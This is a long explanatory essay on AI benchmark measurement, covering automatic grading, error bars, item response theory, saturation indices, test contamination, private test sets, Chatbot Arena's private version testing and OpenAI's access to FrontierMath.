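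Better models don't always take longer to complete a task. In simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6 percent at about 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent at about 75 minutes.

The cost of running a realistic test is also useful to know, because it is roughly what it would cost to have the AI do the job. The average project in the Remote Labor Index is worth $600, so even the $150 limit is a quarter of the human price. But most attempts fail, and a client would have to pay for those as well. If Fable 5 spent the full $150 on all 240 projects and succeeded on 38, each success would cost about $950, plus the cost of checking which ones were good. The real figure is lower, since many attempts cost less than the limit. The automation rate doesn't include cost, so a system that did the same work for a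 tenth of the price would get the same score.

### Can software do the grading?

A benchmark can test some useful tasks and still be cheap to run. Zapier, a company that sells software for automating office work, gives agents jobs in sales, finance and other departments using simulated inboxes, calendars and customer records. According to Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, a program then compares the final state of these records with fixed criteria, without using another AI as a judge. This is cheap and holds every agent to the same standard, but the program can check only what somebody thought to specify. An agent that updates the right record and sends the customer a rude email will pass unless somebody wrote a rule about the email.

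No such rule can settle whether a client would accept an animated advertisement, so the usual alternative is to have an AI model judge the work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index. It opened the AI's work and the professional's in real applications, inspected both and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The Center adjusted the judge's strictness until it matched the human judges' overall verdict on four earlier systems, then tested it on two models that hadn't been used in the adjustment.

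| Systems | Success rate, human judges | Success rate, automatic judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier systems, used for tuning | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The automatic judge put the systems in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean identical orders. That may be enough for someone who only wants to know which model is better. But its estimate of the new models' performance was two to three times too high. When people judged the results, the success rate roughly doubled between the earlier systems and GPT-5.5, while under the automatic judge it rose more than fivefold. This kind of error is unacceptable in a benchmark that tracks progress toward human ability, because it exaggerates the change the benchmark is meant to measure.

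The Center for AI Safety thinks the judge fails because grading this work requires the same skills as doing it. For one project, GPT-5.5 had to model a bathroom in 3D and produce a realistic picture of it. It made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file to discover this, and an agent that handles such software badly may never look. AI judges may also have the wrong taste, since Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by humans.

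The problem looks milder on GDPval, where OpenAI found that its automatic grader agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. But an agreement rate doesn't show whether the grader's mistakes cancel out. If most of them favour the AI, the grader will inflate the score even if it usually agrees with the experts. OpenAI doesn't regard the grader as a full substitute for human experts.

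A sensible compromise is to have software grade everything and people grade a random sample of each new model's work, then use the sample to correct the total. This costs less than having people grade everything, but each new model needs a fresh sample, because the Center for AI Safety's judge was accurate on the systems its builders had tuned it for and inaccurate on the next ones. Without a correction, mixing automatic and human scores can also put models in the wrong order. The automatic judge gave GPT-5.5 a higher mark than human judges gave Fable 5, the stronger model.

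## When can a benchmark tell two systems apart?

A system that beats another by 83 to 81 on a hundred questions might have lost on a different hundred of the same kind. Part of each score, called sampling error, depends on which questions are in the test. A benchmark can tell two systems apart only if the gap between their scores is large compared with this error.

### How much of a gap is luck?

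Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating a test's questions as a random sample from an imaginary, unlimited supply of similar ones. The standard error, which is the typical size of the luck in a score, is then

SE = √[s(1 − s) / n]

where s is the share of correct answers and n is the number of items. For 83 out of 100 it is 3.8 percentage points. The standard error of a gap comes from adding the squares of the two standard errors and taking the square root, which gives 5.4 points here, so a gap of 2 points means very little. By a common convention, a gap counts as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because two equally good systems would differ by that much only one time in twenty.

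The Remote Labor Index has 240 freelance projects, few enough for chance to affect how systems compare. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 15 projects and Claude Opus 4.8 on 20, a gap of 0.9 standard errors that could easily be luck. Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 38, 2.5 standard errors ahead of Opus 4.8.

This calculation wastes information when both systems answer the same questions. Suppose that on a test of 1,000 items one system gets 830 right and the other 810. Treated as separate samples, the scores are only 1.2 standard errors apart. But if the systems' results differ on only 40 items, with the first right on 30 and the second on the other 10, comparing them item by item gives a gap of 3.2 standard errors. The systems were both right or both wrong on each of the other 960 items, so the luck of drawing those items affected both scores equally and cancels out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*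 (2025) gives examples in which this paired comparison detects differences several times smaller than an unpaired one can.

Asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces the noise from a model's varying answers. In an example from Miller, a test of 198 questions can reliably detect a gap of 13.2 points if each model answers once, and 7.5 points if each answers ten times. Repetition can't remove the noise that comes from the choice of questions. Developers can also turn down a model's randomness so that it always gives its most likely answer, but Miller advises against this, because a question that the model would get right 60 percent of the time then counts as one it always gets right.

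Miller calculates that a test needs about 1,000 independent questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 3-point gap. Detecting a gap half that size takes four times as many. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, a 2020 study found that typical test sets in language research were too small to detect many of the differences that papers reported as significant. Comparing more systems also makes it more likely that some differences will appear significant by chance. Twenty equally good systems form 190 pairs, and about nine or ten would pass a one-in-twenty significance test by luck, so the library applies a stricter standard as the number of comparisons grows.

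Miller invented two models, Galleon and Dreadnought, to show how easily people misread a table of scores. Dreadnought scores 3.1 points higher than Galleon on a coding test and 2.7 points higher on a multilingual mathematics test, but 2.5 points lower on a larger mathematics test. Only the last difference exceeds the noise, so Dreadnought's lead on two of the three tests doesn't show that it is the better model. The larger mathematics test has 5,000 problems, while the coding test has only 164. The multilingual test has 2,500 items, but these are 250 questions in ten languages, and a model that can't solve a problem in French will probably fail it in German too. Related items like these are called a cluster, and they provide less information than the same number of unrelated items.

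### Items that are too easy or too hard

Adding items doesn't help much if they have the wrong difficulty. In a ceiling effect, the items are so easy that good systems get nearly all of them right, and the few remaining errors decide the ranking. Some of those errors may be mistakes in the answer key. In a floor effect, the items are so hard that nearly every system fails them, and a better system scores no higher than a worse one.

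Item response theory is a statistical model that places the ability of test takers and the difficulty of items on one scale. Psychologists developed it for human exams. In the version that AI researchers often use, the probability that a system answers an item correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the system's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. When ability equals difficulty, the system has a 50 percent chance of success. Discrimination is how sharply that chance changes as ability moves away from that point. If an item has b = 0 and a = 1.5, a system with an ability of 1 gets it right 82 percent of the time, and a system with an ability of −1 gets it right 18 percent of the time. If a were 0.5, the figures would be 62 and 38 percent, and the item would be much less useful for telling the two systems apart.

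Researchers don't know these numbers in advance, so they estimate them jointly from a table of which systems answered which items correctly. The resulting θ describes ability within one benchmark's subject matter, and *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns against reading it as general intelligence.

The formula also gives the information an item provides about a system, a²P(1 − P), which is greatest when the system has an even chance of answering correctly. The item with a = 1.5 provides 0.56 units of information about a system at its own level and 0.024 about a system three units above it, so 23 such items would provide as much information about the stronger system as one item of the right difficulty. Adding up the information from all the items shows where on the scale a test is precise. Discriminability can mean separating the best current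 systems, which requires information near their level, or separating performers across the whole range, which requires information throughout it.

*Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, 2026) applies the formula to Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions from nearly 1,000 specialists. Its organisers kept only questions that the language models of the time could not reliably answer. Sharma and colleagues gave 29 models the 513 multiple-choice questions that don't involve images. All 29 got the same 85 questions wrong, so those questions could not help rank the models. On the rest, the test was most precise at an ability of −0.35, among the mid-ranked models, and its precision fell sharply above 0, where only the two or three strongest models were.

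The exam was designed to be hard for the best models, but it was better at separating the mediocre ones. Engineering questions had the largest share of their information at the top of the scale, with 69 percent above 0, but they make up only 4 percent of the exam. Mathematics questions make up 41 percent, and less than half of their information was above 0.

These results cover only a fifth of the exam, and the exact position of the peak moved when the researchers restarted the estimation from different random values. Newer models have since overtaken the strongest one in the sample, Claude Opus 4.7, and would sit even higher on the scale, where the test was least precise. But they may also solve some of the 85 questions that every model in the sample failed, and those questions would then start to separate systems.

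Sharma and colleagues also asked whether the exam's eight subject scores measure different abilities, and mostly they don't seem to. Questions from the same subject were hardly more alike in which models solved them than questions from different subjects, and simulations suggested that the analysis would usually have detected clearly separate abilities if there were any. The models' rankings did change from subject to subject more than a single ability would predict, so there may be small differences. But because the subjects may measure much the same ability, their scores may not show a model's particular strengths and weaknesses.

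Item response theory is harder to apply to AI because there are fewer test takers. A human exam can draw on thousands of candidates, while a study of AI may have a few dozen models. Sharma and colleagues had 29 models, and between 14 and 26 percent of their items had implausibly high estimates of discrimination, which they had to cap. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) tested how stable such estimates are by fitting the formula twice on random splits of the data from AdvBench, a safety benchmark. The 25 items that looked most discriminating in the first fit kept only 28 percent of their estimated discrimination in the second. Adding statistical assumptions that limit extreme estimates raised this to 68 percent. A benchmark builder who kept the items with the highest estimates from one small sample would therefore often be keeping items that scored high by chance.

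The formula also makes two assumptions that may not hold in real tests. It has no term for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, and it assumes that once we know a system's ability, its success on one item tells us nothing more about its success on another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that the second assumption can fail even for a model with no memory between questions, because two items may depend on the same additional skill.

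### The saturation index

Item response theory needs each system's answer to each item, but leaderboards usually publish only total scores. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* offers a cruder measure, S, that needs only the number of items and the scores of the five best systems. S ranges from 0 to 1 and is high when those scores are close together.

The calculation begins by shrinking the size of the test. Instead of the number of items n, it uses an effective size, the square root of n:

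n_eff = n^0.5

It then puts the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, into the usual formula for the standard error of a gap:

SE = √[s₁(1 − s₁)/n_eff + s₅(1 − s₅)/n_eff]

Dividing the gap by this standard error gives R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE, and the saturation index is

S = exp(−R²)

If the first and fifth systems have the same score, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap grows, S falls quickly towards 0. In the study, an S of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation, and 0.9 or more as very high.

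Suppose a test has 10,000 items, the best system scores 90 percent and the fifth-best scores 88 percent. The effective size is 100, the standard error is √(0.09/100 + 0.1056/100) = 0.044, and R is 0.02/0.044, or about 0.45. S is then about 0.82, which counts as high saturation. If the formula used all 10,000 items instead, the standard error would be 0.0044 and the same gap would be 4.5 standard errors. S would then be close to zero, and the test would count as not saturated.

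The research team applied the index to 60 text-based benchmarks. They started with 190 benchmarks from 61 reports by major AI developers, kept those that were in regular use and had usable leaderboards, and added others to fill gaps such as multilingual tests. Of the 60, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. Saturation was high or very high in 43 percent of benchmarks less than two years old and 55 percent of those more than five years old. That trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation when the team analysed many properties together. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age. Multiple-choice questions and public tests made no clear difference.

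The other consistent predictor of saturation was test size, with larger tests being less saturated. This result is partly due to the formula, because a given gap produces a larger R on a larger test, even with the discount.

The study's definition of saturation also requires the best systems to score close to the maximum a test allows. But its index uses the best score achieved to date as that maximum, so in practice it measures only how close the top five scores are to each other. LiveBench, a benchmark with regularly updated questions, has an index of 0.99 although its top systems score only about 79 percent. The team calls this stagnation. A better kind of model could spread the scores out again, so some of the 29 benchmarks may still leave plenty of room for higher scores.

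### Is the discount justified?

The discount makes an enormous difference, as the study's own worked cases show. The last column below repeats the calculation without it.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth, points | S | R with the discount | R with all items counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.6 |
| Math-500 (competition problems) | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 1.4 |
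| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | 1.23 | 8.7 |

If every item were counted, only LiveBench would still have high saturation, and the first and fifth systems would differ clearly on the last three tests.

The team discounts item counts because benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and using the full counts would give the biggest tests tiny standard errors and hence low saturation. That isn't a very good reason, because bigger tests do measure more precisely, and a measure of discriminability should reflect that.

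Clustering is a better argument for the square-root rule, because 10,000 related questions can provide only as much information as a far smaller number of independent ones. Miller measured this effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for clusters made the standard error 3.05 times larger, as expected from a test of about 1,030 independent questions. The square-root rule would give an effective size of only 98. For the multilingual mathematics test, which has 2,500 questions, Miller's figures imply an effective size of about 700, while the rule gives 50. Some reduction is therefore right for these tests, but the square-root rule reduces the number far too much, and a test with unrelated questions needs no reduction.

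The strongest argument for a discount is that some errors don't shrink as the test grows. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) studies tests in which an AI model grades the answers. The results depend on which model does the grading and how its instructions are worded, and adding items doesn't average this out. In two applications, ordinary standard errors were 53 to 70 percent smaller than they should have been. More data made the problem worse, because the ordinary error bars kept shrinking around a score that the choice of grader had shifted. This supports adding a fixed amount of uncertainty for each source of error, which researchers can estimate by trying several graders, but not applying the same square root to a multiple-choice test with an answer key.

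Removing the discount would expose another flaw in the index. With an accurate standard error, it would usually fail to detect a tie even among equally good systems. If five systems were equally good, chance alone would separate the highest and lowest scores by about 1.6 standard errors on average. But S reaches 0.7 only when that gap is below 0.6 standard errors, which would happen about one time in forty if the five scores were independent. The discount partly compensates by inflating the standard error, but by an amount that depends on the size of the test and is unrelated to this flaw.

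*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* repeated its analysis with every item counted. The new ranking of benchmarks had a correlation of 0.92 with the old one, but only 18 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The index is therefore reasonable evidence that Math-500 is more saturated than TruthfulQA, but the claim that "nearly half of benchmarks are saturated" depends heavily on a choice the team made for convenience. Paired results for each item would settle whether a particular benchmark is saturated, if developers published them.

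### The Benchmark Health Index

In *Benchmark Health Index*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) look at the whole field of models instead of the top five. They collected scores from the technical reports of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026 and kept the 158 benchmarks with scores reported for at least three models. Their index gives roughly equal weight to three things: how well a benchmark separates models, how much room it leaves for improvement, and how widely the developers of capable models use it.

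The part about separation uses two measures. The first is the share of model pairs that are separable, meaning their scores differ by more than 2 percent of the range between the best and worst scores. The second is the spread between the 10th and 90th percentile scores, which leaves out both extremes so that one terrible model can't make a test look more discriminating than it is.

Humanity's Last Exam came first of the 158, with 0.68 out of 1, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, came 140th with 0.22.

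| | Humanity's Last Exam | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a reported score | 56 | 10 |
| Share of separable pairs | 91% | 62% |
| Spread of the middle 80 percent of models, points | 30 | 14 |
| Room for improvement (0 to 1) | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| Use by capable models (0 to 1) | 0.77 | 0.19 |

Humanity's Last Exam ranks first in large part because it is difficult and popular. Its score for separating models is 0.66, slightly below the 0.69 of AIME 2025, a mathematics contest on which models already average almost 90 percent. A developer looking for a test that separates models should therefore use the index's component scores rather than the total.

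The share of separable pairs can also overstate how well a benchmark tells models apart, because the 2 percent threshold doesn't account for sampling error. On HumanEval, a coding test, 100 percent of pairs are separable, but only four models reported a score. The test has 164 problems, so each is worth 0.6 points. The spread of the four scores implies a threshold of at most 0.4 points, so two models count as separated if they differ by a single problem. By Miller's calculation, even a gap of 3 points on a test of this size can be noise. Zhu and colleagues show that their rankings barely change with thresholds from 0.5 to 5 percent. That is reassuring about the rankings, but the threshold still doesn't test whether a gap between two models is due to chance.

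Their verdict on Humanity's Last Exam can still be compatible with the item-level results from Sharma and colleagues. Most pairs among the 56 models include at least one model far from the top, and the exam separates those pairs well. Its weakness at the top was found on a fifth of the questions, and the full exam has enough questions to partly compensate. For two systems that each score around 45 percent on all 2,500 questions, a gap of 3 points is about two standard errors, even without pairing their results question by question.

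### Separating systems from people

A benchmark can separate systems from one another without showing how any of them compares with people. Most adults would do little better than guess on Humanity's Last Exam, so doubling a system's score there would not show whether it had become more like an average adult. GSM8K, by contrast, can no longer rank the best models, but it can still expose a system that fails at school arithmetic. Zhu and colleagues would use saturated tests only as basic sanity checks. That makes sense for choosing between this year's models, but a measure of progress toward human ability needs many items in the range of difficulty where people's results differ.

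When a benchmark compares a system with people, the human average also has sampling error. Suppose 50 people average 80 percent on a test of 200 items, and their individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. The standard error of their average is 2.1 points. A system that scores 83 percent has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so its 3-point lead is smaller than the standard error of the difference, which is about 3.4 points. Adding items would make the system's score more precise, but researchers would also have to recruit more people to make the human average more precise. Leaderboards often show the human baseline as a line with no error bar, which makes it look more certain than it is that a system has passed it.

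Items can also behave differently for people and for machines. A question that separates good human readers from poor ones may depend on a subtle inference that every language model makes easily, or on trivia that models know and people don't. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) asked 42 language models to predict how well reading-comprehension questions separate stronger students from weaker ones, and their direct predictions were unreliable. Test builders would like to use such predictions because trying out new questions on large groups of students is slow and expensive, but the result suggests that they still need those trials.

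People and systems can therefore be placed on one scale of ability only if they answer the same items, or tests that share enough items to link them, and the items keep roughly the same order of difficulty in both groups. If people find item A easier than item B and models find the reverse, neither item has a single difficulty b. A person and a system with the same total score may then have solved quite different items, so their equal scores wouldn't mean equal ability.

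## Who should be able to see, run and understand the test?

People use "accessibility" to mean at least four things: that the test items are public, that the software that runs the test is free and works on modest hardware, that a layperson can understand the result, and that the organisers treat all developers alike, so that no company gets extra attempts or an early look at the test items.

A benchmark can do well on some of these and badly on others. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer, is free to use and produces a simple ranking, but critics accuse it of favouring large companies. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. Only 12 of its 338 problems are public, but Epoch publishes its testing code and detailed logs of how models tackled those 12.

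Cheap software doesn't help much if people can't run it or interpret the result. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* recommends releasing benchmarks in several sizes, because many scientists work on campus machines or a desktop with a good graphics card. It also finds that practitioners are often unsure how a score relates to their own field. Burnell and colleagues propose percentiles, which are easier to interpret. Most people can understand "better than 70 percent of adults", while a Chatbot Arena score of 1,069 is only meaningful when compared with other scores on the leaderboard.

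Open items cause the most trouble, because publishing a test can ruin it.

### How a published test leaks

SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real bugs from open-source software projects. Many developers train their models on those projects, so the fixes may be in the training data. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported that every frontier model tested could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem text, for some tasks.

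Test questions can contaminate training data even when they are reworded. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) describes how this can happen, for example when people discuss the questions online or when developers train a model on text from another model that closely mirrors the test. A dishonest developer can also reword the questions on purpose to avoid being caught. *DVD* (2026) reports that models trained only on reworded test items still scored sharply higher, and that widely used detection methods failed to detect the contamination.

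Those methods look for different signs of contamination:

| Method | What the tester needs | Sign of contamination | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | The training data | Long strings from the test appear in it | Misses paraphrases and translations |
| Word probabilities | The probability the model gives each word | Even the least predictable words in an item get high probabilities | Later training can erase the signal |
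| Altered text | Only the model's answers | The model picks out or completes the original wording | A capable model may work out the answer |
| Repeated sampling | Only the model's answers | The answers are nearly identical every time | Depends on word-for-word memorisation |
| Added examples | The model's confidence in its answers | Seeing other items from the same test doesn't help | Also reacts to training on related material |

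Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, deliberately contaminated small language models and then tried to detect the contamination by repeated sampling. In most conditions the method did no better than chance, even where simpler methods found the contamination. Checking word probabilities worked better, but *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, notes that later training with human feedback can erase the traces this method relies on. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2026) investigates another problem for testers who see only a model's answers, which is that models may now reason well enough to guess a text correctly without having memorised it.

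*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) introduced the added-examples method and used it to find several possible cases of contamination in recent open models. But a positive result doesn't prove contamination, because a model trained on similar problems may have learned the skill rather than memorised the test. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, concludes that no single method covers every type of contamination. These methods also can't guarantee that a test will stay clean, since the next model may be trained on it.

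### How much does contamination raise scores?

Finding a test item in the training data doesn't show how much it raised the model's score. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect directly with 2,048 small programming tasks. In each task, the model had to fill in one of four possible values, and nothing in the task indicated which was right, so a model that hadn't seen the answer could only guess. Singh trained two versions of each model, one with the answers to half the tasks and the other with the answers to the rest. Every task therefore had a score from a version that had seen the answer and one from a version that hadn't.

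Seeing the answers raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language. The gains were almost the same when Singh reworded the tasks, and ranged from 2.8 to 5.6 points when Singh changed the structure of the data or code but kept the underlying problem.

This is strong evidence that exposure alone can raise a score, but the size of the effect depends on the experiment. Each answer appeared 64 times in training, and Singh chose how strongly that training would influence the model. On a real test, a model may already know how to solve many of the leaked questions, and seeing those in training adds nothing to its score. We therefore can't correct a leaderboard for contamination by subtracting 5 points.

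*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) includes a more realistic experiment with ordinary test questions. A small model trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six entire benchmarks averaged 53.3 percent on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5 percent for the same model trained on 15,000 clean examples. The difference was 18 points on one mathematics contest and zero on another. A version trained on 1.2 million clean examples averaged 61.2 percent, so training on the test questions helped a lot, but less than training on far more clean data.

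Even 3 points would be enough to change many rankings. On Math-500, for example, only one point separates the first and fifth systems.

A rapid rise in scores is not by itself evidence of contamination. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, after finding that models exposed to SWE-bench Verified were more likely to pass its tasks. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. Models also became much better at programming over that period, so the rise could mostly reflect that improvement. SWE-Bench Pro also draws on private software projects, and comparing scores on the public and private tasks would be more informative than the rise alone.

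### What outsiders lose when the items are secret

Keeping the items private is the obvious remedy, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the questions and answers. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The following month, it corrected 135 problems and removed another 12, together 42 percent of the original 350, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. FrontierMath's existence had been public since November 2024, but mathematicians outside the project could not look for most of these errors. Publishing a test lets anyone look for flaws, though it doesn't guarantee that the test is good, as the flaws in SWE-bench Verified show.

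Secrecy is also hard to maintain. A commercial model usually runs on its developer's computers, so testing it means sending the developer every question, though not the answers. Organisers can ask the developer not to keep the questions, but outsiders can't easily check whether it complies.

One compromise is to publish a sample of the problems and keep the rest private. Outsiders can then see what the questions are like and how models answer them. If the two parts are equally difficult, a model that does much better on the public part has probably seen some of it. But this check needs a large enough sample. With 12 public problems, a score of 50% has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so even serious contamination could go unnoticed. Outsiders also have to take the organisers' word that the hidden problems resemble the published ones.

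Another remedy is to use items so new that no model can have trained on the answers. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom go further and use 68 mathematical conjectures that nobody had settled as of August 2026. They can publish every problem because there are no answers to leak. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, so outsiders don't have to trust a human grader. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, for a score of 3 percent. By late October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the problems. Epoch AI had confirmed that every solution was newer than the latest published training cutoff of any model it had tested.

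This test is unusually open, but it doesn't help compare AI with ordinary people, because they would all score zero. Later models can also memorise earlier solutions. Although checking the results may be free, repeating them can cost up to $20,400 per model, at a budget of $300 per problem.

Outsiders can also rely on an independent evaluator, as Burnell and colleagues recommend, so that the owner of a private test isn't its only judge. They still have to trust the evaluator, so they need to know who pays it, what access the developers have and whether it can publish a bad result.

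### Do private tests last longer?

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* did not find that private test sets delayed saturation among its 60 benchmarks, even though models can't memorise answers they haven't seen. The researchers therefore advise against relying on private test sets alone to keep a benchmark useful.

Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to rule out even a large benefit from secrecy. If half of public benchmarks saturated but only a fifth of private ones did, a sample of four private benchmarks would still contain two or more saturated ones about 18 percent of the time. If secrecy had no effect and half of private benchmarks saturated too, the sample would contain at most one saturated benchmark about 31 percent of the time.

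A benchmark can saturate without being contaminated. Five systems that have mastered arithmetic might all score 99 percent on a private test, which would then be saturated but not contaminated. On a public test, four systems might score 60 percent while a fifth that trained on the answers scores 90. A measure based on the gap between the top systems would rate that test as unsaturated, even though it is badly contaminated.

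LiveCodeBench, which keeps adding new programming problems to avoid contamination, also has high saturation in the study. New problems can stop a model from recalling answers, but a benchmark can still saturate if the leading models become equally good at programming.

The study finds more saturation among the 40 benchmarks with documented flaws, including contamination and wrong answers. But these benchmarks were also older, averaging 51.5 months compared with 30.9 for the others. Contamination may have brought scores closer together, or researchers may have had more time to find flaws in the older tests.

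### Private attempts on Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena write their own requests, so the benchmark has no fixed set of questions. Each visitor sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores that account for the strength of each opponent. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by 100 points beats it about 64 percent of the time.

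*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these contests and 243 models. It found that some companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. No academic laboratory tested any private models during the period the paper examined.

This can raise a score even if all the versions are equally good, because each score includes some luck and the highest of several will usually be too high. The researchers, some of whom worked at the AI company Cohere and had entered models of their own, demonstrated this by submitting two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

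They also argued that large companies get more data from the site. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, which they could use to train models to please Arena's voters. In an experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training data from zero to 70 percent raised its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent.

Arena, the organisation that runs the site, disputed much of this. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as capacity allowed, and that large companies submitted more because they built more. It pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the training result doesn't show what would happen with human voters. It also said that the two identical models had overlapping error bars, so their scores differed no more than expected.

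Arena is right about the error bars, but that doesn't answer the objection. Choosing the best score is a problem because identical models get different scores by chance. The error bars imply a standard error of roughly 11 points, so if a company tested 27 identical models, the highest score would be about 22 points too high on average.

Arena estimates the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says it disappears as new votes come in. The two estimates are compatible, because more votes make each score less noisy. The much larger effects in the critics' simulation are harder to accept. The critics report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place but about 50 from 20 versions in another, and Arena objects that they chose the amount of variation arbitrarily.

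The dispute over data is partly about definitions. Arena complained that its critics had reported open models' share of the contests as 8.8 percent, when Arena put it at 40.9 percent. But the critics' paper counts fully open-source models separately from those whose developers release only the trained model. Its figures for the two groups, 8.9 and 29.7 percent, add up to 38.6 percent, close to Arena's total.

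After the criticism, Arena promised to state explicitly that everyone may test multiple versions. If a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, Arena would also label the score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes. The new votes should remove most of the lucky gains. But Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and limit the number of private versions, and Arena's plans didn't include that. The programmer Simon Willison thought Arena's first reply missed the main point, which was that companies could try dozens of models and hide the failures. The unpublished scores would show whether a company had built a consistently good model or picked the one that Arena's voters happened to like.

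### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

FrontierMath raised a different problem, because one of the companies being tested had paid for the test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a planned set of 50. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

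Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model, which set a record on the benchmark. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the arrangement. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu as saying, "We should have pushed harder for the ability to be transparent".

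Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on the problems. In the discussion of *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, an online post about the arrangement, one reader told Epoch to get that in writing. The reader had a point, since outsiders can't check a verbal promise. The agreement also covers only training, so a company that can see the problems could still use them to decide which version of a model to release or which kinds of mathematics to work on.

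Some later evidence points against a large advantage. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports results on 48 of the hardest problems, of which OpenAI could see 28 and Epoch had kept 20 entirely private. Across two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved five of the private problems and three of those OpenAI could see, the opposite of what cheating would produce. But eight solved problems are too few to rule out a small advantage, and they don't show whether the earlier o3 result was fair.

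Epoch responded to the criticism by promising to tell contributors and the public about funding and access from the start. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath, but Epoch has chosen different terms for *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a separate collection of unsolved problems. It charges for access to the programs that check solutions, and promises to offer that access uniformly and never exclusively. A university group may not be able to afford the fee, but a large AI company can't pay to have it excluded.

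## How can a benchmark be extended without breaking comparison over time?

A benchmark that runs for years needs new items because old ones leak or become too easy, but new items make scores harder to compare. If last year's best system got 60 percent on last year's items and this year's best gets 70 percent on new ones, this year's system may be better or the new items may be easier.

### What new items do to old scores

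Adding new items on the same subjects, at the same intended difficulty, changes a benchmark least. But test writers can't match difficulty exactly. If the new items are slightly easier, every system's score rises by a few points, which looks like progress.

Adding a subject to a benchmark changes which ability the total score measures. Suppose system A gets 90 percent in English and 40 percent in physics, while system B gets 80 and 70. A leads when the test covers only English. Once physics counts for half the marks, B leads by 75 to 65, though neither system has changed.

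Adding harder levels to a benchmark changes how much improvement a point represents. A system that gets 90 percent on school questions and 10 percent on university questions scores 50 on a test with equal numbers of both. Of the 50 points it can still gain, 45 must come from university questions.

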